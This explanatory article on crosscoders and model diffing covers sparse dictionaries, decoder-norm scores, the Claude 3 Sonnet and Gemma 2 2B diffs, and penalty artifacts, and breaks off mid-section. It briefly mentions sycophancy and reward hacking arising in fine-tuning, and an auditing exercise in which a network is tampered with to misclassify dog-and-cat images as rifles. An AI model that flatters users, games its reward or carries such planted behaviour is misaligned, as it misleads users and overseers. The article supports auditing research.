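# Crosscoders and model diffing: finding concepts that one model has and another lacks

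## Background: sparse dictionaries and the idea of comparing models from the inside

Model diffing is the study of how two neural networks differ in their internal concepts and computations. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that researchers train on the internal activations of two or more models at once. They can then sort the elements it learns into those the models share and those that belong to only one model. Most of this work concerns language models, and much of it compares a model before and after further training. The main purpose is to find changes that nobody thought to test for.

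### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then updates. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these updates as additive, with each layer adding its output to a running total called the residual stream. An activation from the middle of the stack is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, including information from the surrounding text.

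A single entry in such a vector is, loosely speaking, a neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the obvious way to look inside a model, checking which texts give each neuron a large value, often fails. Chris Olah gave an example in *Interpretability* (2021), a call for research proposals. An auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron will probably conclude that the model is biased, but it is hard to conclude anything from a "wheel/female/tree" neuron that excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron.

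The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but it has far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each concept has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, then the model can represent many more than *d* concepts, with each neuron involved in many of them. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, the concepts interfere with one another, and a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping concept that is present.

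Interference does little harm if each concept is rare. Suppose one number represents both "this text is French" and "this text mentions a dog", and French pushes the number up while dogs push it down. Reading positive values as French and negative values as dogs gives the right answer except when a French text mentions a dog. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) find that as the two concepts become rarer, a decoder with a cut-off at zero recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance of each unexplained.

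Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when a model has no more concepts than neurons. Dictionary methods can find interpretable directions whether or not superposition is the cause. They depend more on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a straight direction. Much evidence supports this for many concepts, but researchers have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces, and a dictionary of directions may represent these poorly.

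### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It takes in an activation, describes it with a few active elements from a long list, and rebuilds the activation from that description. The elements are called latents here, although many papers call them features. In one standard form the two steps are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

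and training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, on average over the activations from a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

Here *h* is the activation and *ĥ* is its reconstruction. The vector *z* holds one strength for each latent, and there are usually several times as many latents as numbers in *h*. The matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> and the offset *b*<sub>enc</sub> make up the encoder, which computes the strengths; ReLU sets negative values to zero. *W*<sub>dec</sub> and *b*<sub>dec</sub> make up the decoder. Column *i* of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the decoder vector of latent *i*, the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its strength *z*<sub>i</sub>. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty. The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative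 to accuracy.

Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, but that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent, which improves a network by following slopes, cannot use it. The sum of the latents' strengths does have a useful slope, but training can lower that sum without making fewer latents active. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder vector halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Designers commonly prevent this by fixing each decoder vector's length at one. Even then, the penalty reduces the strength of latents that are plainly present, a bias that researchers call shrinkage. Some newer designs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* strongest latents for each token.

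No one specifies what the autoencoder should find. The procedure's only inputs are text and the activations that the text produces.

### What a latent stands for

Training gives latents strengths and directions but no names. To name a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it is strongest and look for what they have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give a clear example in *Position*, from a dictionary for general text. The strongest examples for one latent mention Byzantine art, the Blues and Greens of Constantinople, and the Eastern Roman Empire in French and in Spanish. "Byzantine Empire" is a reasonable label, and the range of languages suggests that the latent does not merely match a string of letters.

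A dictionary may hold thousands or millions of latents, so researchers usually have another language model interpret them. They give it texts on which a latent is strong and texts on which it is weak, and ask what the texts in the first group have in common. To score the answer, they have a language model mark which texts contain the proposed concept, then measure how well the marks agree with the latent's strength on each text.

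High scores can be misleading, because sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations (Korznikov and colleagues, 2026, cited by Shi and colleagues). A latent can also match its label on most texts but miss some where the concept is plainly present. For example, one latent for words that start with S does not activate on "short", because a more specific latent for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Even an accurate description only establishes when a latent is active, not whether the model uses it.

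Steering tests how a latent affects a model's output. Researchers add a multiple of the latent's decoder vector *v* to the activation while the model runs, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and watch how the output changes. A positive α amplifies the latent and a negative one suppresses it. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, and the chatbot worked the bridge into every response. If suppressing a supposed refusal latent makes a model stop refusing, the result supports the label, but only to a limited extent. Barez and colleagues warn that a push along one direction may shift several concepts at once or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended route. A latent's name is best treated as a hypothesis about a concept, and steering is one of the better ways to test it.

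### From reading one model to comparing two

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then fine-tune the base model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. Chat fine-tuning uses example conversations and feedback on the model's answers to produce a chat model, which responds as an assistant. Throughout training, developers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, and any two checkpoints can be compared.

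The idea of reviewing models by their differences came out of safety work. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces it to OpenAI's Clarity Team, the interpretability group that Chris Olah led, in 2018. When someone changes a program, programmers use a tool called a diff to list the changed lines, and review only those. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes this as reading 50 lines instead of a million. The Clarity Team hoped that a reviewer who already trusted one neural network could similarly concentrate on what had changed in its successor. An early public account, the 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes the aim as a systematic comparison in terms of high-level concepts, which could also follow a single model through its training. The same post describes an exercise that the team used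 to measure progress in auditing. One researcher tampers with a network, for instance so that it classifies any image with both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and a colleague has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors.

Researchers have reason to expect the diff between a base model and its chat version to be small. According to work by Kissane and colleagues, cited by Lindsey and colleagues, dictionaries trained on a base model largely also work on its fine-tuned variants, so fine-tuning seems to leave most of the internal structure in place. The changes it does make may still matter a great deal, because sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) both tend to arise during fine-tuning. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* suggests that these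 changes probably include most of the circuitry relevant to safety. This conjecture explains why the comparison of base and chat models has received so much attention.

A text diff shows exactly what changed between two versions of a program. Full fine-tuning shifts almost every parameter of a network slightly, so comparing two models parameter by parameter would be uninformative. A useful diff has to compare concepts, and a dictionary only estimates what those are. Errors in the estimate can appear as differences between the models. This is the main technical difficulty with crosscoders, which use one set of latent strengths for both models and a separate decoder for each.

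Older methods, such as SVCCA and CKA, compute an overall score for how similar two networks' activations are on the same inputs. The score can show that two models have diverged, but not which concept appeared or disappeared.

### Searching without a list of suspects

Most checks on a model look for things researchers already have in mind. A behavioural test consists of questions its designers thought of, and, as Barez and colleagues note, it can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent. To build a probe, researchers also start by picking a concept. They then collect labelled examples with and without it, and train a simple classifier to distinguish the two using the model's internal activations.

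When the concept is known beforehand, these simpler tools often work better than sparse autoencoders. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) built 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers trained on a sparse autoencoder's latents did no better than those trained directly on the activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts. Four baselines, including logistic regression and prompting a language model, detected the concepts better than the sparse autoencoder did, and prompting and fine-tuning were better at steering. Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to announce that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

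*Position* replies that all of these tasks supply the concept as an input. A probe cannot discover which concepts a model has, because it must be trained on a concept chosen in advance, while a dictionary produces a list that someone can go through. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) draws the same distinction for a model that only plays chess. The argument shows that dictionaries can do a job that probes cannot, but it leaves open how much of what is in a model they will find.

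Examining a model's internals without a predefined list of concepts has revealed things that auditors were not checking for. When researchers examined the neurons of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, they found some related to mental health, physical disability, pregnancy and parental status. Olah notes that most work on bias at the time dealt with a few categories such as race and gender. The CLIP analysis used single neurons rather than a dictionary, but dictionaries can also reveal unexpected concepts. A single diff can produce thousands of candidates to review, and Anthropic expects only a small fraction to correspond to meaningful risks. If no latent for a concept appears, the model may still hold the concept in a form that the dictionary failed to capture.

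That last limitation matters a great deal for one possible use of model diffing. Developers might train a model only on data from one field, such as chemistry or chess, and exclude text about people and AI as far as they can, so that the model will lack concepts of persons and of itself. Someone would then have to check whether it does lack them. Conversation is a poor test, since a chess model can only output moves, and a model that was never trained on dialogue may fail every question about itself whatever it represents internally. A probe would need labelled examples of personhood in a form that the model can process, and it is far from clear what those would be for a model of chess positions. A crosscoder trained on this model and a general one, whose training text includes people, conversation and AI, would need no such examples. Researchers could search its shared latents for any social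 or self-related concepts that the restricted model was not supposed to have. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

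## How a crosscoder is trained on two models and read

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder from one activation to several. Lindsey and colleagues designed it partly for the layers of a single model, where a concept often persists through many layers and separate dictionaries would list it again at each layer. It also works on activations from different models. Training on two models produces one list of latents for both, along with a measure of how much each latent contributes to each model.

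### One set of strengths, two decoders

Researchers run both models on the same text and record each model's activation for every token at a chosen layer. They usually pick a layer near the middle of the stack. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did so because they expected to find the richest representations there. Each token yields a pair of activations, *h*<sup>A</sup> from model A and *h*<sup>B</sup> from model B, and the encoder turns the pair into a single list of strengths:

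$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{A}\,h^{A} + W_{enc}^{B}\,h^{B} + b_{enc}\right)$$

Each model has its own encoder matrix, but the encoder adds the two results together before applying ReLU. A latent therefore has one strength per token, to which both activations may contribute. From this list, two decoders rebuild the two activations:

$$\hat{h}^{A} = W_{dec}^{A}\,z + b_{dec}^{A}, \qquad \hat{h}^{B} = W_{dec}^{B}\,z + b_{dec}^{B}$$

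Below, *d*<sub>i</sub><sup>A</sup> and *d*<sub>i</sub><sup>B</sup> stand for the decoder vectors of latent *i* in the two models.

Suppose a crosscoder is trained on a base model and its chat version, and only two latents are active on some token. The first, for French text, has strength 3 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. The second, for the start of an assistant's reply, has strength 2 and a decoder vector of length 1 in the chat model and length 0 in the base model. Apart from the fixed offsets, the chat reconstruction is three times the French latent's chat vector plus twice the reply latent's chat vector. The base reconstruction is just three times the French latent's base vector, because the reply latent's base vector is zero.

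A crosscoder has the same encoder and decoders as a single sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' activations joined end to end, and differs only in its sparsity penalty. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 numbers, so the joined vector has 4,608.

Because the two models share each latent's strengths, a crosscoder treats a concept as the same in both if it is present on the same tokens. The concept's direction can be completely different in the two models, so the method can in principle compare models whose internal coordinates have nothing in common. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Yun and colleagues, who fitted one dictionary to all the layers of a model and treated a concept as the same at two layers if it had the same direction in both. One limitation of sharing strengths is that a single latent cannot record a difference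 in when the two models use a concept. If fine-tuning changes the texts on which a concept is active but not its direction, the dictionary needs more than one latent to describe it accurately.

How the activations are prepared affects how the results should be read. The published code for the Gemma replication described below, *crosscoder model diff replication*, drops the first token of every sequence because its activation tends to be unusually long. It also rescales each model's activations separately so that their average length equals the square root of the number of entries, or 48 for Gemma 2 2B. Without rescaling of some kind, a model with larger activations would account for more of the reconstruction error and would tend to get longer decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base model, and this shifted their latents'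 scores towards the chat side. A shared latent's score can therefore be somewhat off centre because one model's activations are larger.

Training a crosscoder on two models takes about as much computation as training two ordinary autoencoders with the same number of latents, which is modest for small models. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues estimate eight hours on one high-end processor to collect each model's activations and ten hours to train each crosscoder.

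### Why the penalty adds the two lengths separately

The loss has a reconstruction error for each model and a sparsity penalty that covers both. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give it in this form, averaged over the training text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{A}-\hat{h}^{A}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert h^{B}-\hat{h}^{B}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\left(\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{B}\rVert_2\right)$$

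For the example token, the penalty is λ × [3 × (1 + 1) + 2 × (0 + 1)], or 8λ.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders commonly fix every decoder vector's length at one, but a crosscoder cannot, because the comparison between the models depends on those lengths. Its loss instead multiplies each latent's strength by the lengths of its two decoder vectors, so halving the strength while doubling both vectors leaves the penalty and both reconstructions unchanged. A vector's length therefore means little by itself, and only the ratio between a latent's two lengths is informative.

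The penalty adds the length in model A to the length in model B. It might seem more natural to treat the two decoder vectors as one long vector and penalise its length, as the stacked autoencoder would:

$$\sqrt{\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert d_i^{B}\rVert_2^2}$$

The two penalties behave very differently when one vector is short. Suppose a latent's chat vector has length 1. Lengthening its base vector from 0 to 0.2 increases the sum of the lengths from 1 to 1.2, but increases the joint length only from 1 to about 1.02. The closer the base vector is to zero, the less a little extra length adds to the joint penalty, whereas the summed penalty rises by the same amount for every unit of length.

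The choice of penalty matters because a base vector of exactly zero is rarely the best fit. Even if the base model lacks a concept, the latent's strength will probably correlate with something else in the base activations, so a short base vector can slightly reduce the reconstruction error. Any such gain keeps the vector above zero under the joint penalty, but under the summed penalty the vector goes to zero unless the gain exceeds the fixed penalty per unit of length. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that summing the lengths produces exclusive latents, while computing one length over both models does not. The summed penalty can also remove a vector for a concept that the base model does represent, which has led to doubts about how many exclusive latents are genuine.

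Lindsey and colleagues also chose the sum because it makes a crosscoder's loss directly comparable to the combined loss of separate dictionaries. With the sum, a shared latent with two vectors of length 1 adds the same penalty as two latents in two separate autoencoders. The joint length would reduce that penalty from 2 to 1.41, and would likewise favor every other shared latent. The joint length gives a better overall trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it may be preferable when researchers don't need to find model-specific latents. They used the sum in all their own experiments.

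### Two versions of the relative decoder norm

After training, each latent has two decoder vectors, and the relative decoder norm compares their lengths on a scale from 0 to 1. Two formulas are in use. Write *a* for the length of a latent's vector in model A and *b* for its length in model B. Minder and colleagues take the difference between the lengths, divide it by the larger one, and shift the result to the range from 0 to 1:

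$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}\right)$$

The code for the Gemma replication computes model B's share of the total length:

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

Both versions give 0 if only model A has a vector, 0.5 if the vectors are equally long, and 1 if only model B has one. They disagree everywhere else. With a chat vector of length 1.0 and a base vector of length 0.2, the difference version gives ½ × (1 + 0.8/1.0) = 0.9 and the share version gives 1.0/1.2 ≈ 0.83. More values, for latents whose longer vector is in model B, are as follows:

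| Shorter length ÷ longer length | Difference version | Share version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The difference version always puts a latent further from the middle, so the same threshold can select different latents in the two versions. Minder and colleagues classify latents as chat-only at scores from 0.9 to 1, as base-only from 0 to 0.1, and as shared from 0.4 to 0.6. Under their formula, a "chat-only" latent can have a base vector up to one fifth as long as its chat vector, so the label means that the latent's score passed a cut-off, not that its base vector is zero.

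The definition of a shared latent also varies. Minder and colleagues require the shorter vector to be at least 80 per cent as long as the longer one. The replication counts latents as shared if they score between 0.3 and 0.7 on the share version, so the shorter vector can be as little as 43 per cent as long as the longer one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues are stricter about exclusive latents, requiring a score above 0.95 or below 0.05. That would limit the shorter vector to a tenth of the longer one's length on the difference version, or about a nineteenth on the share version. Counts of exclusive latents from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking both the formula and the cut-off.

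### The first diff: Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues published the first diff made with a crosscoder. They compared Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, with the base model it was fine-tuned from. The crosscoder had one million latents and used residual stream activations from the middle layer of each model. They wanted to see whether the crosscoder would separate what the two models share from what fine-tuning had added or removed.

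The latents formed three distinct clusters when plotted by relative decoder norm. Most were near the middle, with decoder vectors of similar length in both models. Each end had a much smaller cluster of between four and five thousand latents, one exclusive to the base model and the other to the fine-tuned model. Each of these small clusters is less than half a per cent of the dictionary, which is roughly what one would hope for if fine-tuning changes a few things and leaves most of the model intact.

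Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder within a single model, on activations from before an MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately) and on that layer's output. The latents again fell into three clusters: those found only before the layer, only after it, and in both. Sharp divisions may be common inside neural networks, or the summed penalty may tend to produce them whatever the comparison is. The clusters alone cannot show which explanation is right.

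Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, even though there were few of them. Some had clear meanings, and the published examples concern how an assistant behaves in conversation, but the researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked these examples. They had better results when they started from a token of interest and looked at which latents were active on it, and they call the overall picture mixed. This is a weakness for someone using a diff to find changes that nobody suspected, because choosing a token of interest requires some idea of what to look for.

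Lindsey and colleagues described all of this as preliminary, like results a team might share at a lab meeting. Outsiders could not check it because Anthropic does not release the parameters of its Claude models.

### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Within the same month, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, a post by Connor Kissane and colleagues, repeated the experiment on models that anyone can download. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, again at the middle layer. Their crosscoder was much smaller, with 16,384 latents, and they trained it on 400 million tokens. Half came from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots. A crosscoder can learn a latent only if the training text makes it active, so without conversations it would have little chance of finding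 what chat fine-tuning had added.

The three clusters appeared again. Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 chat-only latents and about 60 base-only ones, a much less even split than in the Claude diff. They did not know whether the imbalance came from Gemma or from how they had trained the crosscoder. Minder and colleagues later sorted the same crosscoder's latents with their own formula and cut-offs, and found 265 chat-only latents, 98 base-only, 14,652 shared and 1,369 that fitted none of the three classes. Their higher counts of exclusive latents probably reflect the different sorting criteria.

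The way the conversations were formatted may have affected the number of chat-only latents. Chat models normally receive conversations in a template with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official template often broke the base model, which had not been trained to handle it. Using the template only for the chat model would have given the two models different tokens. They therefore wrote the conversations as plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", though they suspected that some chat-specific latents are active mainly on the special tokens.

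Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the same layer of the same two models, with the same kind of loss, but used the official template and a dictionary of 73,728 latents. They found 3,176 chat-only and 1,437 base-only latents. Chat-only latents made up 4.3 per cent of this dictionary, compared with 1.6 per cent of the smaller one under the same cut-off. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both explain why Kissane and colleagues found fewer. A count of exclusive latents depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the models, so it is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed the model.

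In the replication, an average of 81 latents were active per token, and the crosscoder's reconstructions accounted for about 78 per cent of the variance in each model's activations. Kissane and colleagues also replaced the real activations with the reconstructions and measured how well each model still predicted the next token. The reconstructions preserved about 95 per cent of the benefit that the real activations provide over replacing them with zeros. The loss still rose by 0.45 to 0.49 per token, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell by more than a third. Kissane and colleagues judged the crosscoder good enough for research, with substantial room for improvement. A difference between the models that lies in the unexplained fifth of the variance will not appear in any of the three clusters.

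### When a shared latent points in different directions

The relative decoder norm compares only lengths. A latent can have equally long vectors in the two models and still push their activations in quite different directions, so researchers also compute the cosine similarity of each shared latent's decoder vectors:

$$\cos(d_i^{A}, d_i^{B}) = \frac{d_i^{A} \cdot d_i^{B}}{\lVert d_i^{A}\rVert_2\,\lVert d_i^{B}\rVert_2}$$

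The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's activations typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a high value is very unlikely to arise by chance.

In the Claude diff, almost all shared latents had closely aligned vectors, which Lindsey and colleagues took as a sign that these latents represent the same concept and serve the same function in both models. Kissane and colleagues found close alignment for the great majority of shared latents in their Gemma replication. In Minder and colleagues' larger Gemma crosscoder, 90 per cent of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9, but the two models' vectors started with the same values, which could by itself favour alignment. Kissane and colleagues' code draws the two vectors' starting values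 independently, so the alignment in their crosscoder must have developed during training.

A few thousand of the Claude crosscoder's shared latents were exceptions, with very low or even negative cosine similarity. They were about as numerous as the latents exclusive to either model. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses a concept from the base model in a new way, but they did not investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who diffed smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, found that low-cosine latents are often active only in specific contexts and tend to respond to a single token. They also built artificial data with known shared concepts whose directions they could rotate from one model to the other. Larger rotations produced lower cosines, as Lindsey and colleagues' explanation would predict. This confirms that the measure detects rotation,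 but not that a rotated concept in a real model is used differently, since later layers might simply read it from its new direction.

A review limited to the two exclusive clusters would miss low-cosine latents. Checking these latents is straightforward for a base model and its chat version, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's parameters and the two models' coordinates still largely correspond. Two models trained separately do not share coordinates, so a low cosine between decoder vectors is expected even when a latent represents the same concept in both. Of the two measures, only the relative decoder norm still applies to such models.

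## How the sparsity penalty makes shared concepts look exclusive

A relative decoder norm near 0 or 1 is informative only if a missing decoder vector means that the model lacks the concept. Minder and colleagues show that this is often not the case in L1 crosscoders, which are trained with the standard sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty. This penalty can leave a latent without a base decoder vector in two ways, even though the base model represents the concept. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a vector that would have helped to reconstruct the base activations. In Latent Decoupling, other latents reconstruct the concept for the base model.

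### Complete Shrinkage

The simplest case has one concept and one direction. Suppose the concept adds an amount *c* to a model's activation whenever it is present, and a latent of strength 1 reconstructs it with a decoder vector of length *w*. On each token where the concept is present, that model's part of the loss is

$$(c - w)^2 + \lambda w$$

and the length that minimises it is

$$w = \max\left(0,\; c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

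The penalty shortens every vector by λ/2, and a contribution smaller than λ/2 gets a vector of length 0. With λ = 0.4, a chat contribution of 1 gets a vector of length 0.8, while a base contribution of 0.15 gets one of length 0. The latent then looks completely exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's 0.15 remains in the reconstruction error.

Because the loss adds the lengths of the two vectors, the calculation applies to each model separately. Taking the same amount off two unequal lengths makes their ratio more extreme. The table gives some other cases for λ = 0.4, using the difference version of the relative decoder norm:

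| Chat contribution | Base contribution | Chat vector | Base vector | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Minder and colleagues put the cut-off for chat-only latents at 0.9, so a latent with a base contribution of 0.15 would count as chat-only even without the penalty. A latent with a base contribution of 0.3 passes the cut-off only because of the penalty. The penalty distorts the score most for concepts that contribute little to either model. If a concept contributes 0.3 to the chat model and 0.2 to the base model, its latent gets the highest possible score, even though the base model represents the concept two-thirds as strongly as the chat model.

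Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived the formula for a single latent in an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They noted that the lasso, a form of regression with the same kind of penalty, has long been known to shrink its estimates. Each crosscoder latent has one strength for both models, so shrinkage that affects one model more than the other has to show up in the decoder vectors, which researchers use to compare the models.

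Wright and Sharkey also measured shrinkage in Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions were on average less than 90 per cent as long as the real activations. Weak latents lost the largest fraction of their strength, as the formula predicts. Latents that were active more often also lost more. The formula does not predict this, because a concept's frequency multiplies both terms of the loss and cancels out. The one-dimensional case therefore explains why vectors reach zero, but does not fully explain which ones do.

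### Latent Decoupling

Latent Decoupling can occur even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose a concept has the same direction in both models, and every latent involved has strength 1 and decoder vectors of length 1 or 0. Out of 100 tokens, the concept is present in both models on 80, in the chat model alone on 10 and in the base model alone on 10.

A crosscoder can describe this pattern with three latents: a shared one for the 80 tokens and an exclusive one for each set of 10. It can also do it with two, a chat-only latent that is active on 90 tokens and a base-only latent that is active on 90. Both descriptions reconstruct every activation exactly, and they compare as follows:

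| Description | Latents needed | L1 penalty, in units of λ | Active latents, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared, one chat-only, one base-only | 3 | 80 × 2 + 10 + 10 = 180 | 100 |
| One chat-only, one base-only | 2 | 90 + 90 = 180 | 180 |

Both versions have the same L1 penalty, so training doesn't favor the one with a shared latent, and the version without it leaves one more latent free for something else. In the version without a shared latent, the "chat-only" latent is specific to the chat model on only 10 of the 90 tokens where it is active. If the concept were always present in both models, a single shared latent and a pair of exclusive ones would again have the same penalty, but the pair would use one more latent.

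Penalising the joint length of the two vectors would break the tie, because the three-latent description would then have a penalty of about 133 and the two-latent description 180. An L1 crosscoder needs the summed penalty for exclusive latents to form, but under that penalty decoupling does not increase the total.

Minder and colleagues looked for decoupled latents in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent's chat vector and a base-only latent's base vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They then checked how often one latent in a pair was strongly active while the other was weak. Some pairs were often active together, as decoupling predicts, but about 60 per cent were active mainly in different contexts, and a few almost never coincided. In these cases the two models seem to represent a concept in the same way but use it on different texts,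 so the exclusive latents reflect a real difference in use even though both models have the concept.

The 109 pairs involve only about 3 per cent of the chat-only latents, so they cannot account for most of the decoupling that Minder and colleagues report. The base model's version of a concept can also be spread over several latents whose base vectors add up to the right direction, and a search for matching pairs will miss that.

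### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues developed a test, Latent Scaling, that detects both artifacts without searching for pairs. It asks how much of a supposedly chat-only latent is present in the base activations. The latent has no useful base vector, so the test borrows its chat vector and finds the multiple that fits the base activations best:

$$\beta_i^{base} = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_x \left\lVert \beta\, z_i(x)\, d_i^{chat} - h^{base}(x) \right\rVert_2^2$$

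The sum runs over tokens *x*, and *z*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is the latent's strength on each. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

$$\beta_i^{base} = \frac{\sum_x z_i(x)\; d_i^{chat}\cdot h^{base}(x)}{\lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert_2^2\, \sum_x z_i(x)^2}$$

Only tokens on which the latent is active contribute to β. If the latent is either on or off, and the concept is either absent from the base activation or present at one fixed size, β equals that size times the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active.

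Even a latent that really is specific to the chat model can have a β above zero, because its direction overlaps with those of other concepts. The researchers therefore fit the chat activations in the same way and take the ratio:

$$\nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{base}}{\beta_i^{chat}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Minder and colleagues checked the ratios against a more direct measure, how much the scaled latent reduces squared error in each model, and the two agreed closely.

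A high ν identifies a false chat-only latent but does not explain it. To find the cause, the researchers split each activation into the part that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses, then repeat the fit on each:

- The error ratio ν<sup>ε</sup> replaces each activation with what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high under Complete Shrinkage, because the base model's version of the concept is still in this remainder.
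- The reconstruction ratio ν<sup>r</sup> replaces each activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. It is high under Latent Decoupling, because other latents have put the concept into the base reconstruction.

The two ratios can be worked out for the examples above:

| Latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunken: contributes 0.3 in chat and 0.2 in base | 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67 | 0 |
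| Decoupled: base reconstruction has the concept on 80 of its 90 tokens | 0 | 80/90 ≈ 0.89 |
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary shared latent | about 1 | about 1 |

Minder and colleagues classify a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. Any choice of thresholds is partly arbitrary, so the researchers also compare crosscoders over a range of them.

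The Latent Scaling formula ignores every token on which the latent is inactive. If the base model has the concept but uses it on other texts, both ratios can be close to zero, as they would be for two latents that are never active on the same token. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation because they cannot tell a concept that chat fine-tuning created from an old one that it moved to new contexts. A latent that passes the test is therefore evidence that the base model does not use the concept on the tokens where the latent is active, which is weaker than evidence that it lacks the concept.

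The test also uses the chat model's direction, so it works only for models that share coordinates, as a base model and its fine-tuned version largely do. For two models trained separately, a ratio near zero would not show whether the concept is there.

### Keeping the strongest latents with BatchTopK

Removing the penalty on size eliminates the cause of both artifacts, but something else must then keep the number of active latents small. Researchers had already tried several such designs for ordinary autoencoders. For example, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) separated choosing which latents are active from estimating how strong they are. Minder and colleagues used BatchTopK, a rule by Bussmann and colleagues that sets the number of active latents directly.

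For every token in a training batch, the crosscoder computes each latent's strength as usual and multiplies it by the summed length of its two decoder vectors:

$$v_i(x) = z_i(x)\left(\lVert d_i^{base}\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert_2\right)$$

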